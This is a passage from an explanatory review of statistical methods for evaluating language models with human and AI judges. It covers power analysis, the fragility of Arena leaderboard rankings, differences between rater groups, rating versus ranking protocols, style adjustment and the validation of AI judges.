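The same approach also works for more complicated studies. *PLURAL* (2026) adds an effect for each country. Its evaluators preferred a model trained on varied cultural values to the unmodified one 66 per cent of the time overall, but in Brazil the figure was 58 per cent, which was not significantly above chance. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) combines the Bradley–Terry model with effects for each listener's tendency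 to choose the first or second clip and for their opinion of each system.

### How many ratings, and who should give them

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation before collecting data. The researcher assumes a true difference between the models and realistic amounts of variation between raters and between items, then generates thousands of artificial datasets. The power is the share of datasets in which the planned test finds a significant difference in the right direction. An equivalence test can be planned the same way, by setting the true difference to zero and counting how often the 90 per cent interval falls within the margin.

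Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, all based on human ratings. In 69 per cent of the experiments, people rated no more than 100 items, and the most common design had three ratings per item. They then simulated studies using the variation found in several large rating datasets. At the higher level of variation, typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items. If a study with the common design finds no significant difference between two models, that is therefore weak evidence that they score the same.

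How researchers assign items to raters also matters. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had three professional translators rate every machine translation of each document, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured stability by how often a second study reproduced the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

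Stability improved most when one rater judged all the systems' translations of the same document. For English–German translation, this roughly doubled the stability measure compared with assigning translations freely. A harsh rater then lowers every system's score, not just the scores of the systems assigned to that rater. For language models, the equivalent is to have the same person judge every model's answer to a given prompt.

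Riley and colleagues also recommend dividing the work equally between raters, although this helped only for German. An unequal division was more stable for Chinese. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread also helped, mainly when the researchers had not followed the other recommendations.

Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but they were considering how to enlarge a study, not how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Riley and colleagues' raters were trained experts, and untrained raters might be noisier.

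A ranking can be stable even when the scores are imprecise. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,900 people compared seven speech systems in ten Indian languages. The order became stable with about 100 raters for seven systems and 200 for five, and with around 1,000 sentences. By then, the rank correlation with the full results was at least 0.95, but the 95 per cent intervals for the scores were still about 17 to 21 points wide. With seven systems, swapping two adjacent ones still gives a correlation of 0.96, so a ranking can reach 0.95 with two similar systems in the wrong order.

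### How a few votes can change first place

A leaderboard ranks models even when their scores are almost tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Testing every set would take too long, so they approximated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that contributed most and recalculated all the Bradley–Terry scores exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, though the method could miss others.

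On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model should win 95 per cent of the time, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

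| Platform | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
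| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are more robust because the benchmark uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are easier to reverse when scores are close, so a larger gap at the top may explain part of the difference. Neither human-judged nor AI-judged rankings were consistently more robust. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top-ranked team, even though game results are not a matter of opinion.

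The method picks the votes whose removal would change the result most, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The Arena result mainly shows that the top two models had almost the same estimated score. To show that the models were equivalent, researchers would need an interval for the gap between their scores and a margin that defines how large a gap still counts as equivalent.

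### Versions of the same model

To study the effect of a training choice, researchers usually compare two versions of one model, and leaderboard scores are least reliable for such pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two models' results against other opponents determine how often one should beat the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the formula:

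logit P(i preferred to j) = k · (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' scores, and k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models. The estimated k was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Because k multiplies the log-odds, a k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 per cent to 57, and one of 70 per cent to 76. If the two scores are equal, the predicted win rate stays at 50 per cent.

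Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 direct contests that did not end in a tie. Based on their results against the same other models, it would be expected to win only 60.3 per cent.

A likely reason is that similar models share many of the quirks that voters like or dislike. These shared quirks cancel out in a direct comparison, so the votes depend more on the few remaining differences. In a simple version of this explanation, k equals 1 / √(1 − c), where c is the correlation between the random influences on the two models' appeal, so a correlation of 0.47 gives a k of 1.37. We can't use Arena's votes to distinguish this explanation from others, such as differences between voters.

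Similar wording also predicted more decisive votes. In a later set of 135,634 votes, it accounted for nearly all of the effect of two models being in the same family. In an earlier set, similar formatting was a better predictor than similar wording, and being in the same family still had an effect after accounting for the text. Similar meaning was a weaker predictor than similar wording or style in both sets. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similar wording makes people vote more decisively.

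Voters also called ties more often between versions of one model (44 per cent of contests) than between unrelated models (35 per cent). The rule for counting ties can therefore affect whether two versions qualify as equivalent. Suppose 44 of 100 votes are ties and the newer version wins 65 per cent of the rest. Its win rate is 65 per cent without ties, but 58 per cent if each tie counts as half a win. Researchers should choose how to count ties when they set the margin.

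The multiplier for versions fell to 1.19 when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, and to 1.21 when they modelled ties separately. It stayed between 1.32 and 1.37 when they used only English prompts, only programming prompts or separate scores for each week. Excluding each model's first four weeks on Arena raised it to 1.64. The multiplier was 0.99 for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other, so launch timing doesn't seem to explain the higher multiplier for versions. In the later votes, the multiplier for versions was 1.24, with a wide margin of error.

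Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models. Ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped order. The correction also did not clearly improve predictions of wins and losses between related models in newer data.

Votes that compare the two models directly avoid the problem. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 votes between two related models, not counting ties, estimated their win rate with a typical error of 3 points. With 3,000 such votes, the error fell to 0.9 points. The same number of votes against other opponents left an error of 2.7 points. Nearly all of that error came from the Bradley–Terry assumption, so more votes against other opponents would barely have reduced it.

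## When the ranking depends on who judges and how they are asked

Two models can tie because raters are indifferent between them or because raters have opposing preferences that cancel out. If half of the raters prefer model A's answers 80 per cent of the time and the other half prefer them only 20 per cent of the time, A's pooled win rate is 50 per cent, the same as if every rater chose A half the time.

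If everyone is indifferent, letting users choose between the models gains nothing, so a developer can pick the cheaper one for all of them. If the raters are split, with model A for everyone, half of the users get the answer they prefer 80 per cent of the time and the other half only 20 per cent of the time. Letting each person use the model they favour would raise that to 80 per cent for everyone.

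Pooled votes can't distinguish these two populations, but a mixed-effects model can if each person votes several times.

### Different raters and different topics

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for raters who contradicted themselves, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) built it mainly to study how raters differ from one another. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, and some conversations were about anything they liked, some about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the first prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words, to reduce the influence of length on the ratings.

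Those models are long obsolete, but the changes in their ranking are still informative. Zephyr-7B did very well on controversial subjects and poorly in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These are among the largest differences, and chance probably explains part of them, since even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. People in different regions may also have asked about different things, but people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

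Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew between 10 and 100 people from a representative US sample, took the model that this group rated highest, and measured how well it suited the population. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population better on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off.

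The most popular model in the US sample had a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but most people preferred one of the others.

Model rankings also differ by topic in more recent votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by subject. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned software or AI. The rank correlation with the overall ranking of the 53 models was above 0.93 for some subjects, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. If more data analysts started using Arena, the overall ranking could change even if the models stayed the same.

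### A leaderboard that represents minorities

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, propose a ranking that would also serve large minorities. Their condition, local stability, assumes that users try only the top k models. It holds for those k models if at most 1/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all of them. For example, no more than a third of users may prefer the same excluded model to all of the top three. A ranking is stable if it meets this condition for every k.

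Bradley–Terry rankings can miss differences between populations because they depend only on pairwise results. In one example, 60 per cent of a population rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. A second population has ten equal groups with different rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, each model beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f.

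In the second population, the top three include every user's favourite. In the first, 40 per cent of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the one-third limit. Moving f up to second place would solve the problem, because every user's favourite is either a or f.

The researchers' method uses several comparisons from each user to tell such populations apart. It builds the ranking in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the users whom earlier choices served poorly. The second-ranked model can therefore be far from second best for the average user.

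Haghtalab and colleagues tested this on simulated users based on Arena data. The users ranked the top 20 models and were grouped into clusters, one for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each user's ranking was a random variation on the Bradley–Terry ranking for that category. When users within a cluster differed little, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated the stability condition for both the top four and the top five models. When they differed moderately, it violated the condition only for the top five. When they differed a lot, it met the condition, because no large group shared an opinion. Two versions of the new method were stable in every case.

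Real users may not cluster so neatly, and one person may want different models for different tasks. The proved guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For a full ranking, it allows at least 64/k of users to prefer an excluded model, which is no restriction until k is above 64. The method also has to choose which pairs of models each user sees, so it doesn't work on votes a leaderboard has already collected.

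### Small portfolios of models

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth in May 2026. That gap gives the first model an expected win rate of 53 to 57 per cent against the fiftieth, depending on the version of the rating formula. The researchers argue that such near-ties come from groups with conflicting preferences, and propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings, called a portfolio.

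They used about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models to fit 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, one overall and the rest for separate languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65 per cent. An algorithm built a portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings covered over 96 per cent of votes, while the overall ranking alone covered 21 per cent at the same threshold. One portfolio of five contained the rankings for Thai, creative tasks in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic, and specialist knowledge in Romanian.

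The 96 per cent is much less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, without specifying beforehand which ranking applies to which voter. A ranking with random but extreme scores would cover about half of all votes, so five of them would together cover 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. Some of the 389 rankings are based on little more than 50 votes, and so few votes can easily produce extreme scores. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. A better test would assign each voter to a ranking in advance and then predict new votes.

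Moondra and colleagues also built portfolios of models. Each voter had seen only two models, so the researchers used the rankings consistent with each vote to estimate the chance that the voter would like a third model at least as much as the winner. The table shows the share of votes for which at least one model in the portfolio had an estimated chance of 80 per cent or more.

| How the models were chosen | Six models | Ten models |
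|---|---|---|
| From rankings picked one at a time | 61.1% | 73.5% |
| From rankings picked by integer programming | 39.3% | 51.9% |
| Top of the overall ranking | 20.9% | 34.5% |

A varied set of models would plausibly serve more people than the top six, which may all have similar strengths. But the sizes of these gains are doubtful, because the lists don't seem to use the same measure of coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both the second and third lists, yet on its own it covers 16.2 per cent of votes in one and 10.6 per cent in the other.

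### The case for keeping a single ranking

An overall ranking gives a reasonable default to the many organisations that can pay for and maintain only one model, and to new users who may not know which group they belong to. It also uses all of the votes, which become sparse when divided by topic. Jung and colleagues' most detailed division of the Arena data has 400 topics with an average of 339 votes each, but 53 models form 1,378 possible pairs, so most pairs are never compared directly within a typical topic.

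Publishing many rankings also gives more models a chance to come first in one of them, sometimes by luck. And dividing into groups requires choosing what to divide by, a choice that can be as contestable as the average it replaces.

These are good reasons to keep an overall ranking, but not to publish it alone. A leaderboard could add results for a few large groups, with confidence intervals, and let users set their own weights. Jung and colleagues built a tool that recalculates the ranking when a user selects topics and changes how much each one counts. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried it, which is enough to explore the design but not to show that it leads to better choices.

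### Scoring answers or choosing between them

The same people can also produce different rankings when researchers ask them a different question. They may be asked to score each answer separately, which is a rating protocol, or to choose between two answers, which is a ranking protocol. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested how the choice of protocol affects both training and evaluation.

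They had GPT-3.5-Turbo score individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of answers. They trained one reward model on the scores and another on the choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human raters compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, both by scoring answers individually and by choosing between pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

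| Reward model trained on | Gain when people choose | Gain when people score |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The reward model trained on choices led by 5.9 points when people chose between answers, but trailed by 0.7 points when they scored answers. The 0.7-point gap is too small to be reliable with 553 test instructions, so two systems that look equal under one protocol may be clearly unequal under the other. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator.

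This experiment used best-of-n selection, not reinforcement learning. The two reward models also had different loss functions and amounts of training data: about 24,600 scores for one and 46,500 choices for the other. But the pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into choices, and when they fine-tuned the model on selected answers.

They also compared the two protocols on 500 pairs of answers that people had judged. The scores and choices gave the same verdict on only 41 per cent of pairs. In most of the other cases, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner, but in 14 per cent of pairs they favoured opposite answers. The published figures imply that chance would produce about 33 per cent agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.11. Some of the disagreement occurs even within a single protocol. People using the ranking protocol agreed with the majority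 of three others only 63 per cent of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half an agreement. The raters' explanations suggest that they also valued different things. In one case, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one, while people scoring it alone marked it down for not following the instructions.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena tries to separate style from the rest of an answer by adding measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

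logit P(i preferred to j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + w · (fᵢ − fⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' adjusted scores, and fᵢ and fⱼ measure a feature of their answers, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages. The weight w is that feature's estimated effect on votes. Each feature has its own weight, and Arena estimates the weights and scores together.

Suppose model A beats model B in 62 per cent of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.49. If A's answers are always one unit longer and w is 0.3, the adjusted gap is 0.19. The formula predicts that A would win about 55 per cent of the time if both models' answers were the same length.

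The main objection to this adjustment is that style may be part of quality. A longer answer may include a necessary step, and a table may make a comparison easier to follow. If longer answers tend to contain more useful content, w will include some of that content's value, and the adjustment will remove it from the score. The unadjusted score estimates which model people choose, while the adjusted score estimates which they would choose if the measured features were equal. Someone deciding which model to offer users may care more about the unadjusted score.

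A single weight for all voters can also miss opposite tastes. If half the voters always choose the longer answer and the other half always choose the shorter one, w will be close to zero, and the adjustment will have almost no effect even though length decides every vote.

Jung and colleagues found signs that people like different styles. They selected 2,143 pairs of answers to maths problems, keeping only pairs where two AI judges agreed on which answers were correct. When only one answer was right, voters preferred it 74 per cent of the time. Both answers were right in 67 per cent of the pairs, and voters still picked a winner in 56 per cent of those. An AI model classed 50 per cent of these winners as concise and 48 per cent as elaborate. Voters may have different tastes, or the same people may want brevity for some problems and detail for others.

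In PRISM, longer answers scored higher, even within the 50-word limit, and refusals scored much lower. But together, the style and refusal measures that Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

### AI judges when several answers are reasonable

An AI judge is another rater with its own standards. Developers usually check it by collecting several human ratings of each item, treating the majority rating as correct, and counting how often the judge agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this check can fail when more than one rating is reasonable.

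Suppose that human raters and an AI judge all think a borderline joke could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic. If the people choose "no" when torn and the judge chooses "yes", they will disagree on every such joke despite having the same view of it. The researchers recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe" that means both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. They prove that without one of these changes, forced choices can't reveal which answers people would have accepted, even if nobody makes mistakes.

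They tested five AI judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset doesn't record whether someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried different values for the probability that the person would have. They then measured how often each judge would agree with the human raters on whether to block a comment.

The usual check, selecting the judge that agrees most with the majority, led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every value of the probability. If the probability was zero, Sonnet was the best choice, matching 61 per cent of decisions. If it was 0.3, Sonnet matched 55 per cent and Mistral Small matched 84 per cent, so the check would have led to a judge that was about 34 per cent worse. The researchers consider 0.3 plausible because two of the AI judges gave answers implying at least 0.3, but the other three implied 0.11 or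 less. We can't tell which judge was better without asking people.

In simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. When the options covered every reasonable response, one rating per item worked about as well as three ratings with the usual options.

### When agreement with the majority conceals a minority

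An AI judge can agree with the majority of raters on every pair of answers and with a minority on none. Suppose 70 per cent of raters always prefer the brief answer and 30 per cent the detailed one. A judge that always picks the brief answer would have this result. A judge that picks it 70 per cent of the time matches the split among raters but agrees with the majority on only 70 per cent of pairs. If the minority's choices were just mistakes, which repeat ratings would reveal, the first judge would be better. Otherwise, developers should report the judge's agreement with each group separately.

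Combining several judges can create the same problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, separate what the judges share from their lasting differences:

logit P(judge k prefers i to j) = aₖ · (μᵢ − μⱼ) + (dₖᵢ − dₖⱼ)

The consensus score μᵢ is the average of all judges' scores for item i, which can be a single answer or a whole model. The sensitivity aₖ measures how strongly judge k's choices follow the consensus, and dₖᵢ is how much more judge k favours item i than μᵢ and aₖ would predict.

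In the researchers' example, three judges compare three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One judge is a coding expert, the other two are generalists, and all three have a sensitivity of 1.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Chance of preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 62% |
| Each generalist | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 15% |
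| Consensus | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | |

The judges together prefer A only 31 per cent of the time, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking puts B, the faulty code, first. More votes from the same judges would only make this result look more certain. Estimating sensitivity alone doesn't help, because a positive sensitivity can strengthen or weaken the consensus order but never reverse it. The full model shows that the expert prefers A, but its consensus still puts B first. To rank A first, someone has to decide that the expert's opinion should count for more on code.

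Yu and colleagues also tested the model on four real datasets. On Chatbot Arena data, it predicted 65 per cent of unseen choices, compared with 58 per cent for both the pooled ranking and a version of the model with sensitivity alone. It beat the pooled ranking by 6 to 9 percentage points on two other public datasets, but by 1 point on the fourth, which was private.

The results also show why high sensitivity doesn't make a judge reliable. On the Arena data, the AI judge GLM-4.5-Air followed the consensus unusually strongly but also had unusually large disagreements with it. If only sensitivity had been measured, it might have seemed like a very good judge.

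The method can't correct for a badly biased panel. The researchers added a judge that always favoured certain models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the others combined. On the Arena data, the rank correlation between the new consensus and the original was only 0.17, though the pooled ranking did even worse, at 0.03. On the private dataset, the correlation was about −0.33 with either method.
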